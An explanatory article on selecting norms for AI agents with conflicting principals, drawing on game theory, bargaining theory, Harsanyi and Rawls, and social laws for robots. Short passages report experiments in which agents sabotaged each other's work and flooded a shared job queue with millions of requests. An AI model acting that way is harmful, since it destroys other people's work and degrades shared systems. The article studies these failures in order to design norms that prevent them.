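# Selecting norms for multi-agent AI systems with divergent objectives

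## What does it mean to select a norm for AI agents with different goals?

An AI agent is a program, now usually a language model with access to tools, that acts on someone's behalf, such as by editing code, bidding for goods, or answering mail. Companies and individuals now run agents alongside other people's agents, and the agents' instructions often conflict. Selecting a norm for such a group means choosing a rule of conduct, a way to detect violations, and a response to them. Most of the concepts involved come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

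In *MPAC*, Qian, Fang and Li (2026) imagine two engineers on one team, Alice and Bob, who each have a coding agent that is allowed to edit everything in a shared repository. Alice's agent looks for security flaws and sets out to fix a bug in two files that handle logins. At the same moment, Bob's agent, which looks after code quality, starts to remove duplicated code from those two files and a third. Neither engineer has authority over the other's agent. The agents' edits may conflict, one agent may silently overwrite the other's work, or, worst of all, the merged code may look fine but be inconsistent. Many rules would prevent this, such as putting security fixes first or having the agents take turns, but Alice and Bob will each care which rule is chosen.

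An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. If Alice owned both agents, she could settle the clash by decree. With two independent principals, nobody can. Qian and colleagues point out that a settlement then has to come from agreement between the principals, an arbitration policy they accepted beforehand, or an arbiter they both recognise.

### Why not give every agent the same goal?

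An agent's *objective* is whatever it tries to bring about. Giving all the agents a single objective might remove the clash, and a company that runs the whole group can do roughly that. But in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) think that changing the agents' objectives is unlikely to help when private, self-interested actors develop the agents separately, since no one can change them all.

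Making each agent more faithful to its owner does not help either. If one agent serves Alice perfectly and another serves Bob perfectly, they will bring Alice and Bob's disagreement into the repository. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) calls the relation between a human and that human's own agent a "vertical" coordination problem, and the relation among several principals, all of whose preferences count, a "horizontal" one. Solving the vertical problem does not solve the horizontal one. Nor does identical software guarantee cooperation. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), copies of one model with incompatible instructions sabotaged each other's work.

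In a more modest version of the idea, Hammond and colleagues suggest that developers might train out dispositions such as vengefulness or the habit of treating every interaction as a contest. That would probably make conflicts milder, but it would not settle whose edit goes first.

### Payoffs, equilibrium and Pareto-optimality

Game theorists describe an agent's objective by *payoffs*, numbers that measure how well each outcome serves that objective. Payoffs can be used to analyze another of Anthropic's experiments, in which agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they flooded the system with automatic requests, up to 30 a second, to get their own jobs through. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

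Suppose there are only two agents, and each either waits its turn or floods the queue. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the first agent's payoff and the second is the other agent's. The figures are illustrative; only their ranking matters.

| | Second agent waits | Second agent floods |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First agent floods** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

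If the second agent waits, the first gets 4 by flooding and 3 by waiting. If the second floods, the first gets 1 by flooding and 0 by waiting. The first agent therefore gets more by flooding whatever the second does. The same is true for the second agent, so both flood and each gets 1.

That outcome is a *Nash equilibrium* (from here on, simply an equilibrium), a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. It is also a bad outcome, because both agents would be better off if both waited. This means mutual flooding is not *Pareto-optimal*, since an outcome is Pareto-optimal only if no other outcome is better for one agent without being worse for another. Mutual waiting is Pareto-optimal, but so is the outcome in which one agent gets 4 and the other gets nothing, so a Pareto-optimal outcome can be unfair.

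### Four kinds of situation

How much a norm can do, and how much it matters which norm the agents have, depends on the way their interests fit together.

Sometimes the agents' interests are identical. Two agents might each get 1 if they make the same choice, whichever it is, and 0 if they do not. They can still fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. In simulated traffic, the two together failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Such agents badly need a shared rule, but either rule suits both equally well. If they can talk in time, one can announce what it will do and the other can follow, since neither has any reason to lie.

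The job queue is a *social dilemma* because each agent gains by defecting, even though all would be better off if they all cooperated. Here everyone can see what cooperation would involve. The difficulty is the temptation to defect, so a norm has to remove the gain from flooding the queue.

Pure conflict is at the far end, as in chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss. No outcome is better for both sides than any other, so no rule can make both better off. Such situations are rare. Dafoe and colleagues cite a classification of games with two players and two choices each, which identifies 144 distinct games based on how the players rank the outcomes. The overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player usually removes pure conflict, because two of the three can cooperate, even if only against the third.

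*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines a *bargaining problem* as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the principals have conflicting preferences. In other words, there is more than one way to cooperate, and different ways favour different parties. Haggling is an everyday example. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents built on the company's Claude models spent a week trading the belongings of 69 employees and struck 186 deals, with no preset negotiation protocol and no human approval of individual deals. The company also ran parallel versions of the market with different models. In these, the same broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when a stronger model represented the seller and for $38 when a weaker one did. The agents on both sides accepted both prices. Either price was better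 for both parties than no sale, but the higher one gave the seller $27 more at the buyer's expense.

### Two rules, and no agreement on which

Stastny and colleagues isolate the difficulty with a small game called asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. The name comes from an old puzzle about two people who want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. In the repository example, let B be the rule "security fixes go first", S the rule "the agents take turns", and Alice's agent the first player.

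| | Second agent follows B | Second agent follows S |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent follows B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First agent follows S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both agents follow B, the first would drop from 4 to 0 by switching to S alone, and the second would drop from 1 to 0, so B is an equilibrium. S is one too, since either agent would drop from 2 to 0 by switching to B alone. Both outcomes are Pareto-optimal, but the first agent prefers B, which gives it 4 rather than 2, and the second prefers S, which gives it 2 rather than 1. If each insists on the rule it prefers, both get nothing. They also get nothing if each gives way to the other, because the first then follows S and the second follows B.

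In a third equilibrium, the agents choose at random. The first follows B two times in three and the second follows B one time in three, which makes each indifferent between its two options. They then follow the same rule only four times in nine, and their average payoffs are about 1.33 and 0.67. Each would do better even under the rule it likes less, which would give the first agent 2 and the second agent 1. Both agents are therefore better off with either norm than with none, but each still has a reason to hold out for the one it prefers.

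A coin toss settles the choice in the symmetric version of the game, where the payoffs are (3,2) under one rule and (2,3) under the other. A coin that both agents can see gives each of them 2.5 on average, and it is hard to find an impartial objection. In the asymmetric version, the coin gives the first agent an average of 3 and the second 1.5. The second agent can object that taking turns would have given both agents 2. Stastny and colleagues show that each of the three answers rests on a respectable principle, which they express as a *welfare function*, a formula that ranks outcomes for the whole group.

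The choice of norm matters most in bargaining problems. Agents with identical interests need a shared rule but do not mind which one. In a simple social dilemma, agents know which rule they need, but it has to be enforced. In a bargaining problem, agents disagree about which rule to adopt, and enforcement cannot settle that disagreement. Punishing defectors is also irrelevant, because neither agent gains from a mismatch.

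Real cases rarely fit a single category. Fishing fleets that share a lake face a social dilemma, because each gains by overfishing a stock that all depend on. Once they agree to limit the catch, they also face a bargaining problem over how to divide it, since dividing it by fleet size favours different fleets than dividing it equally. A norm that resolves the dilemma therefore has to favour some fleets over others.

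### What a norm consists of

Stastny and colleagues give a formal definition for two agents. A *policy* is a complete plan: for every history of observations and actions, it fixes what the agent does next. A norm is then a list of six items,

*N* = (Π₁ᴺ, Π₂ᴺ, p₁, p₂, Π₁ᵖ, Π₂ᵖ).

The first two items are the sets of policies that comply with the norm, one set for each agent. p₁ and p₂ are tests that each take what an agent has seen so far and return "true" if a deviation has occurred and "false" if not. The last two are sets of punishment policies. An agent follows the norm if it uses a compliant policy while its test returns "false" and a punishment policy whenever it returns "true".

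When agents play Bach or Stravinsky repeatedly, "always B" is a norm in this sense. The compliant policy is to play B, the test is whether the other agent has played anything else, and the punishment is to keep playing B. This punishment is enough because an agent that switches to S while its partner stays at B gets 0. The job queue needs a harsher punishment because an agent that floods while its partner waits gains 1 in that round. The partner's response has to lower the agent's later payoffs by more than that. If the partner floods in return, the offender gets 1 per round instead of 3.

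"Always S" and "always B" meet the definition equally well. The definition distinguishes norms from other things but does not rank them. Under it, each agent also applies its own test to its own observations, so two agents can honestly disagree about whether anyone has broken the rule.

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) defines the norm more narrowly, as only the instruction, such as "do not post toxic content", and treats the mechanism that detects and penalises violations as separate. This division is useful for studying how enforcement fails. The wider definition, which includes enforcement, makes it harder to overlook that an agent that gains by ignoring an instruction has little reason to follow it when breaches draw no response.

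### Conventions, protocols and mechanisms

"Norm" is easy to confuse with related terms such as "convention" and "social norm". A *convention* is a regularity of behaviour that solves a coordination problem and could have been otherwise, as when some groups greet each other by shaking hands and others by bowing. This is David Lewis's 1969 account, which *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still calls the received view. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) draws on Cristina Bicchieri to distinguish conventions from social norms. People follow a *social norm* because they expect enough others to follow it, and because they expect others to think they should and perhaps to penalise them if they do not. With a mere convention, they do not expect penalties. "Always B" falls between the two because it sustains itself once in place, as a convention does, but the second agent has a standing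 reason to want it replaced.

A *protocol* fixes the form in which agents communicate. Two widely used protocols are the Model Context Protocol, through which an agent calls outside tools, and Agent-to-Agent, through which one agent delegates tasks to others under its authority. Both, according to Qian and colleagues, assume a single principal. Their own protocol, MPAC, is for agents with several principals. Under its stricter settings, agents must announce planned changes before making them, a coordinator looks for overlaps and issues a conflict report, and the contested files freeze if nobody with authority resolves the conflict in time. Alice and Bob would learn of their clash before it did any damage, but they would still have to decide whether security goes first.

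A *mechanism* goes further and produces the decision. It is a procedure that turns what agents report or do into an outcome, sometimes with payments. In *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026), agents send confidential reports, and the mechanism returns private recommendations and rewards. The underlying idea, which *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) takes from standard microeconomics, is that different rules of the game lead to different equilibria. Suppose payoffs are in money, and the first agent must pay the second 1.5 whenever both follow B. Rule B then gives each agent 2.5, and both prefer it to S, so they no longer disagree. But somebody has to enforce the payment and know the payoffs, and an agent that hopes to be paid has a motive to misstate its own payoffs.

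### Who does the selecting

A designer may write the rule before the agents interact. Dafoe and colleagues call this the planner perspective, in which the planner seeks the welfare of the whole population rather than that of one agent or its owner. Developers are already doing some of this for their own products. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reports that before letting its agents negotiate with other people's, Anthropic is consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the opposing party. Such rules bind only the developer's own agents.

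The owner of the platform where the agents meet can hold more of them to a norm, because it can remove offenders. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, marketing agents had to obey standards adapted from Meta's advertising policies, and an agent that the platform removed earned nothing afterward. Alternatively, a mechanism can compute a rule from the agents' preferences, or the agents can choose one themselves by negotiating or voting.

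A norm can also arise without anyone selecting it. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) contrasts research on explicit rules, which institutions or designated authorities enforce, with research on rules that grow out of repeated local interaction. In the second line of work, a norm has "emerged" once a large enough share of the agents follow it. The agents in the paper's model have no values or rulebook; they observe those around them and adjust. One behaviour can still become dominant, and where agents' interests differ, it will suit some better than others. Agents that arrive later may have to accept the existing norm. *NormGym* (2026) puts a newcomer into a simulated community with a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm, which the newcomer has to infer from what the others do and which acts are penalised.

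## By what standard is one norm better than another?

Choosing between norms requires a standard beyond Pareto-optimality, because more than one candidate can meet it. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, rule B gives payoffs of (4,1) and rule S gives (2,2), and both are Pareto-optimal.

A second widely accepted requirement is *impartiality*: swapping the agents' names should not change how good an outcome is. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a game whose two equilibria pay (15,10) and (1,11). Each agent prefers a different one. But an impartial judge must regard (1,11) as exactly as good as (11,1), and both agents do better under (15,10) than under (11,1), so (15,10) is the better equilibrium. This argument does not rank B and S, because swapping the agents' payoffs in B gives (1,4), which one agent prefers to S's (2,2) and the other does not. Choosing between B and S requires a more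 contentious principle.

### Four standards

The candidates are easier to compare if the agents can choose the rule by flipping a shared coin, which may be weighted. If they choose B with probability p, the first agent expects 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 2p, and the second expects p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − p.

In the table, V₁ and V₂ are these expected payoffs. The *disagreement point* (d₁, d₂) is what the agents get if they don't agree on a rule, here (0,0). M₁ and M₂ are the most each agent could get from any deal the other would accept.

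| Standard | What it selects | Probability of B | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | the largest V₁ + V₂ | 1 | 4, 1 |
| Egalitarian | the largest value of the smaller gain, V₁ − d₁ or V₂ − d₂ | 0 | 2, 2 |
| Nash | the largest (V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂) | 0.5 | 3, 1.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | the Pareto-optimal point where (V₁ − d₁)/(V₂ − d₂) = (M₁ − d₁)/(M₂ − d₂) | 0.5 | 3, 1.5 |

The utilitarian total is 4 + p, which is largest when the coin always picks B. The second agent never does better than the first, so the egalitarian standard maximises 2 − p and selects S. The Nash product, (2 + 2p)(2 − p), peaks at 4.5 when p is one half, compared with 4 under either rule alone. The Kalai–Smorodinsky standard requires gains in proportion to the most each agent could get, which is 4 for the first and 2 for the second, so the first should gain twice as much. A fair coin does that, and gives each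 agent three quarters of its maximum.

### The axioms behind the formulas

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) listed conditions that a reasonable agreement between two rational bargainers should meet, and proved that only one formula meets them all: maximizing the product of the two bargainers' utility gains over having no agreement. There must be no alternative that both prefer. If the set of possible payoffs is symmetric, both bargainers must get the same. Removing options they would not have chosen must leave the agreement unchanged, a condition now known as *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Nash's set-up also requires that the agreement not depend on the unit used to measure each agent's utility, because an agent's choices among risky prospects determine its utilities only up to an arbitrary zero and unit.

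In the running example, the condition about units largely determines the answer. Halving the first agent's payoffs changes B to (2, 1) and S to (1, 2). This game is symmetric, so the agents should get equal payoffs, and a fair coin toss between B and S gives each an expected 1.5. Doubling the first agent's payoff to restore the original units gives (3, 1.5). Anyone who thinks the units are arbitrary therefore has to treat the original, asymmetric game as equivalent to the symmetric one.

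Most bargaining problems cannot be made symmetric so easily, and for them Nash needs independence. He rescales the payoffs so that the point with the largest product becomes (1,1). No available point can then have a sum above 2, because a suitably weighted coin toss between that point and (1,1) would give a product above 1, the maximum. All the options therefore fit inside a symmetric square with one side along the line where the payoffs add up to 2. If every point in the square were available, symmetry and efficiency would select (1,1). Removing the unavailable points takes away only options the bargainers would not have chosen, so by independence (1,1) remains the answer.

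Independence has the awkward consequence that improving a rule for an agent can leave that agent worse off. Suppose rule B is improved for the second agent, so that it gives payoffs of (4, 1.4). For any given payoff to the first agent, the second can now get at least as much as before. Yet the Nash product is now highest at B itself, which leaves the second agent with 1.4 instead of 1.5.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution. They replace independence with a *monotonicity* axiom, which requires that an agent not lose when the options improve for it and the other agent's maximum stays the same. With the improved rule B, their solution gives the second agent 1.625.

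But the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution responds to options that nobody would use. If the original game also has a third rule that pays (5,0), the Nash solution stays at the fair coin. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to B two times in three because the first agent's maximum has risen to 5, and the second agent's payoff drops from 1.5 to 1.33. Stastny and colleagues say this solution has "resource monotonicity", which they define as no agent becoming worse off when some payoff rises. The second agent's loss shows that the solution satisfies only the narrower form of the axiom.

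*Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (Samet and Kalai, 1985) shows that, given some weak additional axioms, only a family of solutions it calls egalitarian is fully monotonic. These solutions reflect the idea that partners should receive equal compensation for cooperating, which requires a way to compare one partner's utility with another's.

The best-known defence of the utilitarian sum is a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that each agent, and the group as a whole, ranks risky prospects by expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every agent is. The group's ranking must then follow a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, and impartiality suggests equal weights.

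In bargaining, the outcome with the highest total utility can be one that a party would refuse. *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* therefore derives a version of utilitarianism that considers only outcomes at least as good for everyone as the disagreement point. One of its axioms requires Pareto-optimality only where there is no conflict, meaning that a single outcome gives every agent its maximum. Replacing that axiom with a weak form of Pareto-optimality for all problems admits exactly one more solution, the egalitarian one. The two standards that differ most sharply over B and S therefore share nearly all their axioms.

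### Comparing one agent's payoffs with another's

If the developer of the second agent triples all its payoffs, B now yields (4,3) and S yields (2,6). This changes neither agent's preferences, so each would still accept the same gambles.

The utilitarian choice nevertheless switches to S, whose total is 8 against 7 for B. The egalitarian choice moves toward B, to a coin flip that picks B with probability 0.8 and gives each agent an expected 3.6. The Nash solution stays the same because the largest product is still the largest after every product triples. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also stays the same, because the second agent's gain and its maximum both triple.

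The utilitarian and egalitarian answers are undefined until someone specifies how one agent's units relate to the other's. (They also give an agent a reason to misreport its payoffs, a problem for mechanism design.) *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) points out that the two answers need different kinds of comparison. A utilitarian has to compare differences, to determine whether the second agent gains more from a switch to S than the first agent loses, and the result doesn't depend on where each agent's zero lies. An egalitarian, who gives priority to the worst-off agent, has to compare levels to identify that agent.

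Many economists have held that comparing different people's satisfaction is meaningless, because nobody can observe another person's satisfaction. Harsanyi answers that people make such comparisons all the time, for example when they decide which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. In his theory, the same basic psychological laws govern everyone's preferences, so a person with Bob's biology and life history would have Bob's utility function. To compare herself with Bob, Alice asks how well off she would be with his circumstances, biology and life history. That question has a correct answer, though she may well get it wrong.

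This defence works better for Alice and Bob than for their agents, because engineers choose the scale of a reward signal in training, and two such signals have no shared psychology behind them. Comparing the principals' stakes seems more sensible, though even that is hard when the principals are companies.

Money can serve as a common scale. Nash observes that if bargainers can pay each other and value money in proportion to its amount, his solution gives them equal money profits. In the running example, they would adopt B, which yields 5 in total, and use a payment to split it into 2.5 each. The egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky standards give the same split, and the utilitarian standard allows it. But this agreement depends on counting a dollar the same for everybody, and a dollar usually matters more to a lone developer than to a large company.

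Standards that avoid comparing payoffs across agents are suitable when the units are arbitrary, but when the units measure real stakes, these standards ignore how much each party has at stake. For example, if the second agent's payoffs tripled because Bob's livelihood now depends on the code, the Nash solution would still be a fair coin flip.

### Outside options and bargaining power

Suppose the payoffs are the original ones, but Alice's agent can copy the repository and work alone, which is worth 2.5 to it. Bob's agent still gets nothing without a deal. Alice's agent will no longer accept S, which pays it only 2, and it will accept a coin flip only if the coin picks B at least one time in four.

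The Nash product becomes (2p − 0.5)(2 − p), which rises until p reaches 1. The Nash solution therefore moves from the fair coin to B. The second agent's payoff falls from 1.5 to 1, although neither rule has changed and the second agent has done nothing. The next table gives the probability of B in all three versions of the game.

| Standard | Original game | Second agent's payoffs tripled | First agent has an outside option of 2.5 |
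|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Egalitarian | 0 | 0.8 | 0.83 |
| Nash | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.78 |

The egalitarian figure in the last column comes from equalising gains over the disagreement point. An egalitarian who cares about final payoffs would stop at 0.25, the least the first agent will accept, and leave the agents with 2.5 and 1.75. *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* (Rachmilevitch, 2010) derives that solution from a set of axioms, one of which requires that an agent whose fallback improves must not end up with less.

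A standard must reward bargaining power like this to some extent, because an agent will abandon a norm that leaves it worse off than it would be alone, unless somebody can force it to stay. But this argument supports only a probability of 0.25, and the Nash solution gives 1. The rest of the shift, from 0.25 to 1, makes sense if the solution is a prediction of what equally skilled bargainers would agree to, which is close to how Nash presents it. The solution is harder to defend as a view of what is fair. Even as a prediction it may be poor for AI agents, since sales in Anthropic's experimental market showed that a stronger model can get a better price for the same goods.

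The philosopher John Rawls objected to letting "threat advantage" shape the terms of cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* illustrates his worry with John Locke's social contract, in which people know their own wealth and position when they bargain. Because even a government that excludes them is better than none, women and propertyless men might rationally agree to give up their political rights, and the result would be unjust despite their consent.

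Threats make the problem worse. Nash limits his analysis to cases where neither party can affect the other without consent. Agents in a shared repository can overwrite each other's work, so this condition fails. Suppose Alice's agent has no outside option but can credibly threaten to reduce Bob's agent's payoff by 1 if there is no deal. With a disagreement point of (0, −1), the Nash solution is again B. The threat gets Alice's agent its favourite rule, even though carrying it out would gain the agent nothing. A standard that counts such threats therefore gives agents a reason to acquire the means of making them. A designer could avoid this by setting the disagreement point at what each agent would get if neither interfered with the other's work.

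### Choosing without knowing which agent one will be

A more radical way to exclude bargaining power is to ask which rule a person would choose without knowing which side they would be on. Harsanyi and Rawls both used this thought experiment and reached opposite conclusions.

*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi, 1975) has the chooser assume an equal chance of being each member of the group and maximise expected utility, which amounts to choosing the highest average. In the running example, B offers an even chance of 4 or 1, which is worth 2.5, and S offers a certain 2, so the chooser takes B. Rawls's choosers, behind what he called a *veil of ignorance*, use the *maximin* rule and so judge each arrangement by its worst position. The worst position is 1 under B and 2 under S, so they take S.

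Harsanyi thought maximin plainly irrational. Someone who followed it would turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a dull one in New York because the plane to Chicago might crash, however small the chance. Applied to a society, maximin would give the only dose of an antibiotic to a patient dying of cancer, who would gain a few months, rather than to an otherwise healthy patient whom the drug would cure. In the running example, maximin would still select S if the first agent's payoff under B rose from 4 to 400, because S spares the second agent a loss of 1.

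Rawls accepted implications of this kind. He argued that sacrificing the worst-off for a larger total treats them merely as means. Harsanyi replied that denying people a resource they had no prior claim to does not treat them merely as means. If it did, he added, sacrificing one person's urgent need for another's trivial one would be a worse case of the same wrong.

They also disagreed about probability. Rawls rejected the equal chances because no evidence supports them. Harsanyi answered that nobody can avoid probabilities, since a person who follows maximin behaves as though the worst case were certain. That reply is strong against a gambler but weaker against someone looking for a principle that can be justified to each person who has to live under it. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the two differ over moral ideals rather than decision theory. Harsanyi's equal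 chances express impersonality, while Rawls's refusal of probabilities expresses autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality. This seems right, because the second agent's owner could accept everything Harsanyi says about rational gambling and still feel that "you might have been the first agent" is a poor answer to a complaint about B.

The veils also hide different things. Harsanyi's chooser knows what everyone wants, but not which person they will be. Rawls's choosers do not know even their own values, because an unjust society may have shaped people's existing desires, and Rawls did not want those desires to determine what counts as just. The difference matters for AI agents with hostile instructions. If a company tells its agent to wreck a competitor's work, Harsanyi's chooser counts the agent's success as a benefit to weigh against the harm. Rawls would want principles to determine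 which aims deserve to count before any such weighing.

Citing Rawls in support of S would be a stretch, though. He meant his principles for the basic institutions of a society, not for a conflict over two files. In later work, he also identified the worst-off by their share of "primary goods", such as income and opportunities, rather than by utility. For agents competing for a job queue, the counterpart might be a guaranteed share of bandwidth, which an operator can measure without comparing the agents' utilities.

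The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry collects further objections. Amartya Sen argues that the choice behind the veil is indeterminate because several principles are reasonable. Lara Buchak argues that the choosers would give extra weight to the worst-off without giving them absolute priority. Ronald Dworkin objects that a hypothetical agreement binds nobody, which is the most troublesome objection for independent principals. Rawls's defenders reply that the thought experiment only clarifies what people already believe about justice. Bob can still object that he never agreed to anything, though this reply may satisfy philosophers.

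### Contracts for AI systems

Contractualists hold that a rule is justified if the people it affects would agree to it under fair conditions. An AI agent could apply this test by estimating what the parties would agree to, and could fall back on familiar rules when it has no time to work through an imaginary negotiation. But the parties may disagree about what makes conditions fair, in which case the agent has no single negotiation to imagine. If developers also disagree about this, their agents may fail to coordinate.

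*Bargaining Over Bias* proposes the alternative of real negotiation, in which an AI system's stakeholders bargain over the fairness settings that its designers now usually fix alone. Their contract would set how much disparity between groups to tolerate, how heavily to weigh harms, and how much accuracy to give up. In simulations with 20 stakeholders and 150 rounds, requiring unanimity never produced an agreement. A two-stage procedure, which first narrows the range around the median position and then applies Nash bargaining, always did. The stakeholders' summed satisfaction was 4.06 under the two-stage procedure and 2.54 under Nash bargaining alone.

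Those figures do not show that the two-stage procedure is fairer. Adding up satisfaction applies the utilitarian standard, which assumes that one stakeholder's satisfaction can be compared with another's. Nash bargaining is designed to meet a different standard, so it could score lower even when it satisfies its axioms. The score also leaves out the effects on people the system later judges.

### Joint owners with different beliefs

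So far the agents have agreed about the facts and differed only in what they want. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two parties who also hold different beliefs and might build or buy one machine to act for both. If they cannot agree on how it should behave, each may get a separate machine, and the two machines will compete. Critch therefore asks what a Pareto-optimal policy for the shared machine would look like.

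One might expect it to maximise a weighted sum of the owners' utilities, with the weights fixed in advance. Critch proves that this is right if the owners share the same beliefs, and that in general it is wrong if they do not. A policy is Pareto-optimal only if, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, the machine chooses each action to maximise

w₁ · P₁ · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂ · E₂[U₂].

Here E₁[U₁] is the first owner's expected utility according to that owner's own beliefs. P₁ is the probability that the first owner assigned to everything the machine has observed so far, given its actions. The terms for the second owner work the same way. An owner who predicts the observations well keeps a high P, so the machine gradually gives that owner's interests more weight.

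In Critch's example, a robot has to divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. They could tell the robot to cut the cake in half, which is worth 20 to each, or to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each expects to win that bet, so each values it at 0.9 × 30 = 27, and both prefer it to sharing.

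No fixed weights can reproduce the bet. The robot gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below one third, splits it in half if her weight is between one third and two thirds, and gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above two thirds. In each case, at least one owner expects less than 27. Under Critch's formula with equal starting weights, a red cake makes Alice's weight nine times Bob's, so the robot gives her the whole cake.

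The shift can be drastic over time. Suppose Alice gives each of ten events a 60% chance, Bob gives each a 40% chance, and all ten happen. Her weight relative to his grows 1.5-fold with each event and about 58-fold in all. Bob agreed to this in advance, but by then he has little reason to remain a co-owner, so the arrangement needs some way to hold him to it.

The bet may also not be good for the owners. They both like it only because they disagree about the sensors, and they cannot both be right. An observer who thinks red and green are equally likely values the bet at 15 for each owner, less than the 20 each would get from sharing. A designer who relies on the owners' own beliefs should therefore build the betting robot, while one who relies on better information should split the cake between them.

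Critch's theorem also assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree after talking. The theorem does not determine the starting weights. A machine that serves only one owner is also Pareto-optimal, and Critch leaves open how to guarantee each owner at least as much as they could get without the deal.

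## Can a designer write the rules in advance?

A designer who expects agents from many owners can publish rules before any of them arrive. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, called such rules *social laws*. One of their examples was a plan at Stanford to fill a building with about 100 mobile robots, which members of the department would program individually. If everyone programmed freely, the robots might have to negotiate or appeal to a central arbiter at every step. A rule that each robot keeps to the right of the path prevents head-on collisions without negotiation or an arbiter.

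A social law in this sense only forbids actions. It is *useful* if every agent can still get from any of its important states to any other, whatever the other agents lawfully do. Each ban makes the other agents easier to predict when an agent plans, but also leaves that agent with fewer options. For example, forbidding all movement would prevent every collision between robots, but no robot could reach its destination.

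### A traffic law for six stations

In *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000) study robots on a circular track. At each step, a robot moves one station clockwise or counterclockwise, or stays put. Robots collide if they are at the same station. The obvious law makes every robot move clockwise at every step. This law is useful because no robot catches up with another and each one visits every station, but it leaves the robots nothing to decide.

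A better law has two bans. A robot may not stay if another robot is at the station directly behind it, and it may not move back unless the two stations behind it are empty. Suppose the track has six stations, numbered clockwise, with robots A, B and C at stations 1, 2 and 4.

| Robot | Stations behind it | Lawful moves | Where it can end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at 1 | 6 and 5, both empty | back, stay, forward | 6, 1 or 2 |
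| B, at 2 | 1, where A is | forward | 3 |
| C, at 4 | 3, which is empty, and 2, where B is | stay, forward | 4 or 5 |

No station appears twice in the last column, so no combination of lawful moves causes a collision. If B could stay, A might run into it, and if C could move back, it would meet B at station 3. Moving forward is always lawful, so each robot can reach any station within five steps, whatever the others do.

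Two-dimensional grids need more elaborate laws. Shoham and Tennenholtz's simplest law sends all the robots along a single winding route through every point of an n-by-n grid, so a trip to a neighbouring point can take about n² steps. A second law, with one-way lanes and priority at junctions, lets a robot reach a destination n steps away in about 3n steps, provided the robots can sense their neighbours and are few relative to the size of the grid.

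### Why useful laws are hard to find

Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law is *NP-complete* in their general model. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to such a problem, but no known method finds an answer quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

Useful laws are hard to find because bans interact. The proof encodes an NP-complete puzzle in which the solver chooses a truth value for each letter so that every statement in a list, such as "x or y or not z", is true. In the encoding, an agent must pass through a row of states, one for each statement. To get past the state for "x or y or not z", it can take an action called x, y or not-z, but each action works only if the law forbids its opposite. A law that forbids not-x so that the agent can use x in one state therefore stops it from using not-x in a later one. A law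 that gets the agent to the end of the row amounts to a consistent choice of truth values, so anyone who could always find useful laws quickly could also solve the puzzle quickly.

This difficulty matters less because the designer only has to solve the problem once, before the agents start. Some restricted versions are also tractable. When few transitions are possible from each state, a fast method exists if the number of important states is fixed and the plans that connect them are short and have predictable results. Dropping any one of these conditions makes the problem NP-complete again.

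### Choosing among useful laws

The circular track has at least two useful laws, so a designer needs another criterion to choose between them. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz suggest preferring a *minimal* law, one where no other useful law permits everything it permits and more. The law with two bans is minimal. For instance, letting B stay would also require banning A from moving forward. A minimal law leaves agents room to adjust when their goals or surroundings change.

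They also consider *simple* laws, which require agents to tell few situations apart. Even a robot without sensors can follow "always move clockwise", but to follow the minimal law it must know whether the stations behind it are empty. Similarly, a rule that lets drivers overtake when the opposite lane is clear only works if they can see that lane, so a complete ban on overtaking may be safer at night. Some laws are both simple and minimal, but a designer often has to trade one quality for the other.

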